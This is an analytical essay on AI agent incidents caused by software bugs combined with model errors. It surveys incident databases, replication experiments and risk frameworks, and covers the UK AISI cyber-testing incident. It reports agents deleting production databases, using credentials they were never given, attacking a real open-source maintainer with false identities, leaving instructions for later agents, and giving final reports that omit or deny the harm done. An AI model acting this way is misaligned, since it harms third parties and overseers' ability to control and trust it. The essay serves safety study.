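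Safeguards need the same testing, because they are software too. One of Wu's repairs, a program that retried failed operations, silently stopped about 20 other scripts. A tool meant to keep the list of scheduled jobs correct created a duplicate job three times. Wu now tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one.

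## What incident records show about accidents and attacks

A company can test its own agents, but to learn what goes wrong elsewhere it has to rely on public incident records, which several groups now keep. These records show roughly how many incidents had no attacker. Nobody has counted how many of those were compound failures, and most of the records have no place to note that a bug and a model error occurred together.

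### How many incidents had no attacker

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that collects reports of agent incidents and tries to reproduce them. The project found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers kept 199 for study. In each of these, a source supported the report, and an action the agent chose either did harm or served an attacker.

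The collection has 13 incidents with no attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Attacks grew much less, from 50 to 59. Attacks still outnumber incidents with no attacker over the whole period, 109 to 90, but the attack count combines real losses with attacks that researchers staged to show they were possible.

| Type of incident | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
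| Real harm | 72 | 62 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration on a product | 89 | 1 | 76 |
| AI developers' evaluations, and attack campaigns in threat reports | 38 | 27 | 4 |
| All | 199 | 90 | 82 |

(The figures for the 38 evaluations and campaigns come from subtracting the other groups from the totals.)

In a prompt injection, an agent obeys text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, as if its user had written it. ROGUE-AI calls this root cause "untrusted instruction", and it is the most common one in the collection, with 82 incidents. Nearly all of them are demonstrations, because researchers look for such attacks and publish what they find, while few people stage accidents such as deleting a database. The incidents are therefore good evidence that products are vulnerable to prompt injection, but little evidence of how often criminals use it. Only two cases involved real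 harm, which may be an undercount because victims can easily fail to notice that someone has copied a file.

The count of accidents also needs correcting. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 27 almost certainly come from developers' own evaluations, because threat reports describe attacks by definition. So some of the rise in accidents from 13 to 77 may be due to developers publishing more about their tests.

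Language models assigned the labels. Another model relabelled the 72 cases of real harm without seeing the first labels. It agreed with them in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 on the root cause. Even if there was an attacker in all six cases where the labels disagreed on this, at least 56 of the 72 cases would have had no attacker.

### Why another registry gives a lower share

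*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. It marks harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. For example, researchers showed in 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

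| How the event surfaced | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In the registry, 87 of the 184 cases of realised harm (47%) had no adversary. But the registry also covers self-driving cars and other machines that don't use generative AI. Among the records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 81 involve realised harm, and 34 of those (42%) had no adversary. In ROGUE-AI, the share with no adversary was 86%.

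The two projects include different incidents. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and it counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately from other real harm. Including all ten of those campaigns would lower its share only to 62 of 82, or 76%. The rest of the gap probably comes from criminals' own agents and from the registry's heavier use of security sources. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents, but it's hard to see how that would produce this difference.

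Accidents account for a large share of the recorded harm, from two-fifths to nearly nine-tenths depending on what one counts.

A third figure comes from the data-security company Cyera's article *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) used a language model and a manual review to narrow 7,246 public records to 344 cases, and they report that 188 of these had no external attacker. I would not rely on this count, because elsewhere the article describes the 188 as cases that involved production systems, and its three categories of damage add up to 218. One example, an exposed database of Sears customer records, also looks like an ordinary misconfiguration.

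### Whether the records can show a compound failure

ROGUE-AI gives each incident one root cause, and when a report lists several, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule favours model errors over bugs. The coding guide has a "platform flaw" label for failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, but the project excludes incidents with that label from its set of 199. It left out 45 verified incidents for this and other reasons, and the paper doesn't include a count for each reason.

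Only two of the 199 incidents carry another label, "failure escalation", which covers cases in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm. The label seems to fit the accidents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, but the researchers label DataTalks.Club "wrong target" because the agent destroyed the wrong resources. The count of two is therefore not a reliable measure of how often repairs go wrong.

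Kumar and colleagues assign each record to one of eight families according to how the event started. "Conventional vulnerability" and "no-adversary autonomous action" are separate families, so a record can't be in both. Each record can also carry several codes from a list of ten agent risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and the average is 2.14 codes per record. One code, "cascading failures", covers faults that spread beyond their origin, but it doesn't distinguish bugs from model errors.

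A third collection doesn't separate accidents from attacks. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public repositories, including cases with chatbots and voice assistants. They describe 12 ways the interaction between people and an agent broke down, such as "limited visibility" and "insufficient control". An incident can fall into several of these categories, and they also record how independently the agent was working. They have no category for ordinary bugs, and they excluded failures that arose outside the interaction between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

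METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it hid its actions. These scales suit the study of misalignment, but an agent that unknowingly read only half a table and reported the wrong total would score zero on both.

### What the replications add

ROGUE-AI's experiments come closer to the counterfactual test than any of these labels do. The paper includes 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication contains the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report, and nearly all have a control without it. Code checks the files, accounts or messages to determine whether harm occurred.

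One replication is based on an accident in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. In the replication, the user reports a broken search. The project's tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five models tested, never wiped them in 60 further sessions.

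Across the 48 replications without an attacker, the five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This suggests that both the setup and the model's choice mattered. If somebody had connected the tests to the live database by mistake, the accident would be a compound failure.

Not all 48 are compound failures, because some of ROGUE-AI's hazards, such as a very long inbox or a payment amount in an unexpected unit, are not bugs. The agent is not always at fault either. In one replication, iCloud had moved a user's files online and left empty placeholders on the computer. Both Codex and Claude Code copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals in every session. A careful person might have done the same, because the copies had passed the check that the user asked for.

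Another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool result that showed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. Many of those 64 look like model errors when judged by what a competent operator would have done with the same information. The other 100 are harder to judge. Some of the sessions probably involved attacks.

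Warning the models about a hazard made them do harm less often. A note after every tool result stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in one of 40 sessions on the replications it had failed most often, and the other models did harm in up to 62% of sessions on theirs. With an unrelated note of the same length, the models still did harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Developers can add such a warning only if they already know about the hazard.

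### The PocketOS deletion under six schemes

Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's production disk on a guess, using an overpowered token and an older Railway interface that lacked the website's 48-hour delay.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the agent's "autonomous decision" as the reason for the label. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the case as an example of "no timely intervention", and Halamish and Tokarev list it under deletions.

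*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a broader scheme, in which an investigator can record three kinds of factor for the same incident: the system's design, including its harness; the context, including the task and tools; and the agent's errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting.

In the table, the codes for ROGUE-AI, the registry and Ezell's scheme are what their published definitions imply.

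| Scheme | Code for the deletion | Place for the missing delay |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Harm from the agent's decision | None in its explanation |
| ROGUE-AI (Wang, Alam and colleagues) | Wrong target | None |
| Registry (Kumar and colleagues) | Realised harm, no adversary, agent acted | None that names it; OWASP codes could cover the token |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | No timely intervention | Indirectly, as a lack of time to stop the deletion |
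| Halamish and Tokarev | Deletion and code destruction | None |
| Ezell and colleagues | Conclusion from insufficient information, excessive tool access | Yes, as a fault in the tool |

If a researcher counted the causes of a hundred such deletions with "wrong target" as the only label, they would count PocketOS as an agent mistake and not also as a software bug. They would then naturally recommend making agents check what they are deleting, which is good advice but overlooks the repair that Railway made to its own software. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the agent's guess together with the broad token and the lack of a confirmation step, but it does so in prose, so somebody would have to read every report to count such combinations.

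ROGUE-AI's results also show that a single root-cause label explains little. Differences between root causes account for 18% of the variation in how often the models did harm, while differences between individual replications account for 75%. In a further experiment, the researchers reran the first harmful step of 208 sessions with the same model, changing one thing at a time, such as adding a warning or removing time pressure. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those, two or more changes each did so on its own.

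### How public reports distort the picture

Deletions make good news stories because they have a victim, a specific time and often an apology from the agent. Data loss accounts for 32 of ROGUE-AI's 72 cases of real harm, while fabrication is the root cause in only six of all 199 incidents. Yet in fault-injection tests, agents that received partial data gave a false answer in more than a third of runs. I suspect that such answers are common in business but almost never reach a journalist, because the people who receive them either don't notice the errors or quietly correct them.

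Companies also have little reason to publicise an internal fault they have fixed. Wu's one-person system produced 22 silent failures in eight weeks, while ROGUE-AI found 13 incidents without an attacker for all of 2025. Most of Wu's failures would not qualify for ROGUE-AI's collection, but they suggest that many failures are never made public.

Even public incidents are easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in their two repositories. One had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. If the repositories were compiled independently, this overlap would imply about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 incidents in all. Both rely heavily on the press and so tend to include the same stories, which would make the true total higher. Differences in how the same incident is titled could make it lower.

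Some records err in the other direction by including events that have little to do with an agent's behaviour. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* describes a fault that stopped people from uploading files for about four hours. The entry reports no harm beyond inconvenience, but it was automatically labelled an AI incident. That label seems wrong, because the OECD's definition requires harm to people, property, rights, communities, the environment or critical infrastructure. Counting such outages would exaggerate the number of accidents without providing any information about compound failures.

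First reports are often inaccurate. ROGUE-AI's checks led to corrections in 76 of the 253 records, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. In one case, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The OECD's entry on PocketOS still describes "significant data loss", although the company appears to have recovered its data.

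Growth in the use of agents makes trends especially hard to interpret. Seventy-seven accidents in ten months is about 92 a year, seven times the figure for 2025. If people also gave agents seven times as much work, the risk per task didn't change. Reports of attacks depend partly on the number of security researchers, which has presumably grown more slowly than the use of agents. Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, on the contrast with aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for agents, such as accidents per million tool calls.

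### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues argue that public databases can't establish causes because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. They list three kinds of evidence that developers and the companies running agents should keep.

Investigators need a log of everything that went into and came out of each component, including both the harness and the model. A log of the model alone would show that Claude Code's agent had lost its earlier reasoning in spring 2026, but not that the software had sent the server a request to remove it. Investigators also need the model's written reasoning, though it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

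Investigators also need the exact versions of the model and software, the settings, and a record of recent changes so they can try to run the task again. In a serious case, they may need access to the harness's code or to the model itself.

Finally, they need records from the tools: what the agent requested, what the tool returned, any errors, which credential the agent used, and the tool's state before and after. When the furniture shop's agent deletes customer accounts after receiving an empty list of orders, its log would show the empty list, but only the order service's log could show that the list was empty because the database was overloaded. A different company may hold that log.

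The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. In ROGUE-AI's tests, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A detailed public account can't always replace the logs either. Grigorev wrote at length about the DataTalks.Club deletion, but when the researchers tried to replicate a "terraform destroy" accident with an old state file, neither Codex nor Claude Code deleted anything in three runs each. The researchers say reports of such deletions usually give the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool results that led to it.

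Most public records lack this evidence. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's access to tools for any of their 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. Some of the missing material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies publish an edited version and keep the rest for investigators. They also recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation. The extension helps only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted. Anthropic's usual 30-day retention period would have been too short for the backup failure in Wu's system, which went unnoticed for 60 days.

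## Whether AI risk analyses neglect these failures

Risk analyses influence what companies test for and what regulators require, so a kind of failure they leave out can easily go untested. Seven prominent documents deal with unreliable models, insecure software or dangerous capabilities, but none has a separate category for harm that occurs only when an ordinary bug and a model error combine, though OWASP's list of agent risks comes close.

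### What seven documents cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures. It also warns that agents could compound the problem because people have less chance to step in before harm occurs.

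The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other published lists and classifies them by subject and cause. It has a category for "lack of capability or robustness" and another for security vulnerabilities. Under cause, it assigns each risk one responsible entity, which can be a human, an AI system or "other".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. A bug in a harness doesn't bring the model closer to a threshold, however badly it makes the product behave.

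The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the most powerful models how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists "lack of performance reliability" among the traits that can make a model a systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to property. The duty depends on the harm, so a compound failure could trigger it. The PocketOS incident probably would not, since the company recovered its data.

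Most of the ten agent risks on OWASP's list involve an attacker. The most relevant exception is "cascading failures", in which a single fault spreads through connected agents. The fault can be an invented fact or a corrupted tool, so the category can include both the model errors and the software bugs in a compound failure.

| Document | Unreliable models | Ordinary bugs | Both together | What follows |
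|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Own section | No separate category | Partly, through access and permissions | Nothing binding |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Own category | As security vulnerabilities | No category | Nothing binding |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Capability thresholds, regular risk reports |
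| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Capability thresholds |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A possible source of systemic risk | Mainly as weak security | No category | Reports of serious incidents |
| OWASP's list for agents (2026 edition) | Partly | As vulnerabilities | "Cascading failures" | Voluntary advice |

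### The case for neglect

In the first edition of the MIT repository, about 37% of the risks were unintentional and 35% intentional. These figures don't support an argument that AI risk analyses overlook accidents because they sort risks by intent.

A better criticism is that risk categories separate problems that occur together. Cursor's agent at PocketOS guessed wrongly about a disk, which sounds like unreliability. It also searched for a token that nobody had given it, which sounds more like loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains in its chapter on loss of control that the danger depends heavily on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. All three factors help explain the deletion at PocketOS, but an analyst who classed it as a reliability problem might not look in that chapter.

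The frontier frameworks also assess models more than products. A Claude Code bug of 26 March 2026 made the agent forget its reasoning, although the model had not changed. The bug could not have triggered a capability threshold, and testing the model without that version of Claude Code would have missed it. Developers test models inside harnesses, but customers may have a different harness a month later.

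Test suites can also omit failures that no attacker caused. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. An attacker triggers every InjecAgent case, whereas 92 failures in the registry involved no attacker. InjecAgent was designed to test attacks, so the omission is not an oversight. However, a company that used only such benchmarks would not learn how its agent responds to, for example, an empty list of orders.

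Mylius (2025) observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the frontier companies did not describe in detail a structured method for identifying hazards. In their frameworks, the companies start from a few dangerous capabilities and work out how to contain them. An engineer looking for compound failures would instead start from the whole product and ask how its parts could go wrong together.

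### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that software engineers already know how to deal with these bugs. They have used tenant filters, narrowly scoped access tokens, deletion delays and separate backups for decades. A new category of AI risk might even do harm if it led a company to refer a missing tenant filter to its AI ethics committee instead of a database engineer who could fix it quickly. Data protection law already requires companies to report leaks, whether or not a model was involved.

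Reliability engineers are also starting to study agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard covering hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites standards for safety-critical electronics, including those in nuclear plants. Once the relevant part of the EU's AI Act applies, it will require high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults in the systems themselves or their environment.

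This reply is right about ordinary bugs but less convincing about bugs that combine with model errors. Wu's thousands of tests passed during most of the assistant's silent failures, and the developers in Chen and colleagues' study often took no clear position on whether to repair the model or the harness. Knowing how to fix a fault doesn't help if each team on a project thinks the other is responsible for it.

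Defenders of the frontier frameworks can also say that these documents deliberately cover only catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Defenders can argue that covering smaller failures too, such as lost car rentals, would distract the people responsible for preventing mass deaths.

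That argument is a persuasive defence of the documents' scope, because none of the accidents at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS or WorkOS came close to meeting OpenAI's definition. But the frameworks rely on filters, access controls and tests, which are all software, and an ordinary bug in one of these can matter to catastrophic risk even if the same bug would be trivial in a shopping site.

The third reply is that the known losses were mostly recoverable. But Grigorev and Crane got their data back only by luck, and the company whose database Claude Opus 5 destroyed reportedly recovered only part of it. Backups also can't undo a leak or help someone who made a decision using a wrong revenue total and never learned of the mistake.

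Finally, more capable models may notice more faults. The fault-injection tests only partly support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better than weaker models in the same family after an explicit warning but worse without one. Better models will probably reduce the harm from bugs that leave visible evidence, but there is much less reason to expect this for bugs that leave none.

### When a compound failure could be catastrophic

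The damage from an accident at one company is usually limited to what that company's agent can reach, but a fault in something that many agents share doesn't have this limit.

Suppose 100,000 businesses each use an agent, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per day of losing its database. About 100 businesses lose a database on a typical day, and their hosting companies can probably help them. Now suppose instead that the only failure is a bad update that, once every 1,000 days on average, makes every agent delete its business's database. The average loss is the same, but all 100,000 businesses need help on the same day. As with safeguards, a common cause makes recovery less reliable than it would be if the failures were independent, because suppliers and support staff plan for separate accidents.

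Ordinary software has already failed on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes were very disruptive but easy to notice, whereas an agent that receives bad data can keep working and spread the damage to other systems. Faults in shared infrastructure can also affect many agents. In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic reached about 30% of Claude Code users, though it only made their answers worse. Gradual releases reduce this danger if somebody notices the fault before the release is complete.

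The other obvious danger is an agent in control of a critical system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as examples. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. But a compound failure doesn't need a long plan, because one wrong command can do serious damage if nobody can reverse it.

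The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how a similar failure can happen without AI. In both, a flight-control program received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. These were not compound failures in the sense used for agents, because the program followed fixed rules and its designers had made it depend on one sensor. But as in agents' compound failures, an automatic system kept acting on bad data that looked valid.

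The compound failures documented so far have mostly damaged data and accounts, so harm to critical systems remains a prediction. How serious the danger becomes will depend largely on what people let agents control.

### Bugs in safety training

A fault in the work that is supposed to make models safe could reach every copy of a model. OpenAI researchers had a vivid experience of this in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a small language model to write text that people rated highly. The model's score for each piece of text was, roughly,

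*r* − β*K*,

where *r* is the predicted human rating, *K* measures how far the model has moved from ordinary writing, and β sets the size of that penalty.

While reorganising the code, somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the score. Reversing that sign alone would have given −*r* + β*K*, which rewards strange writing and would probably have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the penalty, leaving −*r* − β*K*, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

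This was purely a software bug, because the model learned exactly what the code rewarded. It did no lasting harm, but it matters because it made the model competent at the wrong thing rather than merely broken.

Anthropic has disclosed less dramatic errors. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), early versions of Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions, including requests to help plan attacks. Anthropic attributed this largely to a training dataset it had accidentally omitted. It found the problem before release and corrected it.

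In a 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed another technical error. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, the code that assigned the rewards could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Developers usually want to avoid this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out any bad intentions, making its reasoning less useful for predicting what it will do. The error doesn't prove that the model learned to do this.

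Errors like these can be hard to spot during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a popular open-source library for training language models. One training method uses the ratio between the probabilities that the current model and a reference model give each token. The code should have used each token's own ratio when correcting a penalty, but with one setting it used the average ratio for the whole text. If three tokens had ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, for example, the code used 1.5 for all three.

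Training appeared to go well because the measured error fell and rewards rose. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with the published specification for the DeepSeek-V3 model. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it without such a comparison. That seems too strong, because the paper itself suggests auditing the ratio for each token, which a simple automated test could do. Nobody knows how many models the bug affected or how much worse they became.

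The paper's broader statistics deserve less weight. It reports that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent, meaning only a complaint, audit or manual review revealed them. But one of its main examples is the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which wasn't AI. The paper also miscalculates its own example of the failure budget it proposes. Five weighted failures in 100,000 requests use up 5% of a budget of one per 1,000, but the paper's table lists 50% and a warning. These problems don't undermine the account of the TRL bug, which anyone can check in the code.

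A fault in training would lead to catastrophe only if the resulting model were dangerous and later tests missed it. The case of Opus 4's missing dataset is reassuring because Anthropic's tests revealed the problem. But tests also run on software, and several went wrong in 2026.

### The UK test incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet.

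In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so this was technically a near miss.

Several decisions about the test made the incident possible. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It also hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI says these design choices were common in such tests.

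An ordinary bug also played a part. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. An agent may try more extreme methods when its task appears impossible. The bug can't explain every case, because in some runs an agent behaved this way with the correct instructions.

The difference between models suggests that their conduct mattered a great deal. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

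This was not a controlled comparison, however. AISI's report doesn't give the number of misconfigured runs for each model, so Mythos 5 may have had a disproportionate number of them. The nine runs also don't represent nine fully independent decisions to leave the test, because one agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

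*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the models' conduct more directly. It put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
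|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

All the models faced the same kind of situation, so most of the difference must come from the models. Greater capability did not reliably make them more careful. OpenAI's rate rose with each newer model, while Anthropic's rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. The researchers can't say whether Anthropic's later models behave better or are just better at recognising when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

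In another experiment, the researchers returned to the original attack and added evidence to the agent's summary of its work. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

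A competent security tester who had read that summary would have stopped, so Mythos 5's conduct in these experiments was a model error that lack of information can't excuse. In the original incident, the agent had less evidence, but it also reasoned poorly. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file.

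On the present evidence, Mythos 5's conduct and the open internet access were both necessary, but these experiments don't measure the effect of the misconfigured prompts. To measure it, AISI would have to run the same model many times with the correct prompt and many times with the faulty one. If correct prompts cut the rate from 21% to 5%, for instance, most of the incidents would be compound failures, whereas if the rate hardly changed, the bug would be incidental.

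The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* describes the agents' actions and the lack of harm, but its summary doesn't mention the faulty prompts. A researcher who relied on the summary would probably attribute the incident to the models alone.

The role of a bug is clearer in an earlier set of incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the open internet. Without that mistake, the models could not have reached those systems.

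Whether the models also made an error depends on what they saw. A human tester who had been told that everything was simulated might reasonably attack a realistic company website, at least until the evidence suggested otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in the case involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model's reasoning favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. That case looks like a compound failure, but the other three are harder to judge.

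Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but left out a set from runs that also had internet access, so it missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Scientific American reported that Meta also gave a model internet access through a testing error, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. The magazine quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to lumping these incidents together because the failures differed, but sees inadequate monitoring as the common factor. The causes call for different fixes, since Anthropic's partner and Meta needed to verify that their tests were disconnected from the internet, while AISI needed to reconsider whether its tests should be connected at all.

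UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm even if a model behaves unexpectedly. The same rule would be sensible for a furniture shop. Before connecting an agent to its accounts, the shop should assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong and that its tools will sometimes return misleading results.

### How engineers analyse a whole system

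Accident researchers studied such interactions long before language models existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, among others. He argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity, where small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

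An agentic product can have both the complex interactions and the tight coupling that Perrow described. In Wu's assistant, a log message became a news digest about a crisis that never happened, and a disk can be deleted nine seconds after an agent makes a bad guess. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices add complexity. One of Wu's repairs had this kind of side effect when it stopped about 20 other scripts.

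Perrow's theory is hard to test because complexity and tight coupling have no agreed measures. After an accident, it is easy to describe almost any system as having both. Engineers also get little guidance from the theory beyond simplifying the system, slowing it down or not building it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out a more practical approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people and software in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as specified. Investigators think NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost this way in 1999. Its legs probably jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

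Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For the furniture shop's agent, which deletes unused customer accounts, an analyst would take four steps:

1. Identify the losses and hazards. The shop could lose customers' records, and the hazard is the deletion of an account still in use.
2. Draw who controls what. The manager instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the account service, and the order service tells the agent who has bought something.
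3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The agent might send it when it shouldn't, fail to send it when it should, send it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and decide what would prevent it.

One unsafe command in this example is "delete these accounts" when the agent has an incomplete list of orders.

| How it could happen | What would prevent it |
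|---|---|
| The overloaded order database returns an empty list | The order service reports an error, or says how many orders exist |
| The list is incomplete, and the agent ignores a customer's message about her lamp | The account service refuses to delete an account with recent messages |
| The list was complete when the manager approved the deletion, but new orders have arrived | The account service checks for orders again just before deleting |
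| The agent stops halfway through reading a long list | The harness blocks the deletion until the agent has received every page |

The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the bug or the model is the "real" cause, and several remedies work against more than one fault. For example, if the account service checks for orders itself, it will protect a customer whether the list was cut short or the agent misread it. The check needs a working data source, since a query to the same overloaded database could also come back empty.

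The main criticism of STPA is that it doesn't estimate probabilities. An analysis of a real product could identify hundreds of unsafe commands without showing which is most likely or how much a repair would reduce the risk. Leveson replies that probability estimates for software errors and human decisions are often little more than guesses. She has a point, but a company with a limited budget still has to choose which problems to fix. It can use STPA to find the scenarios and fault-injection tests to estimate how often an agent gets them wrong.

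The results also depend on the analysts, who can't prove that they have thought of everything. This is a bigger problem for agents than for aircraft, because a pilot has a fixed set of controls, while a coding agent can write new programs. An analyst can't list every command such an agent might use, but can list the effects that matter, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside the company, and put safeguards in the systems that carry them out.
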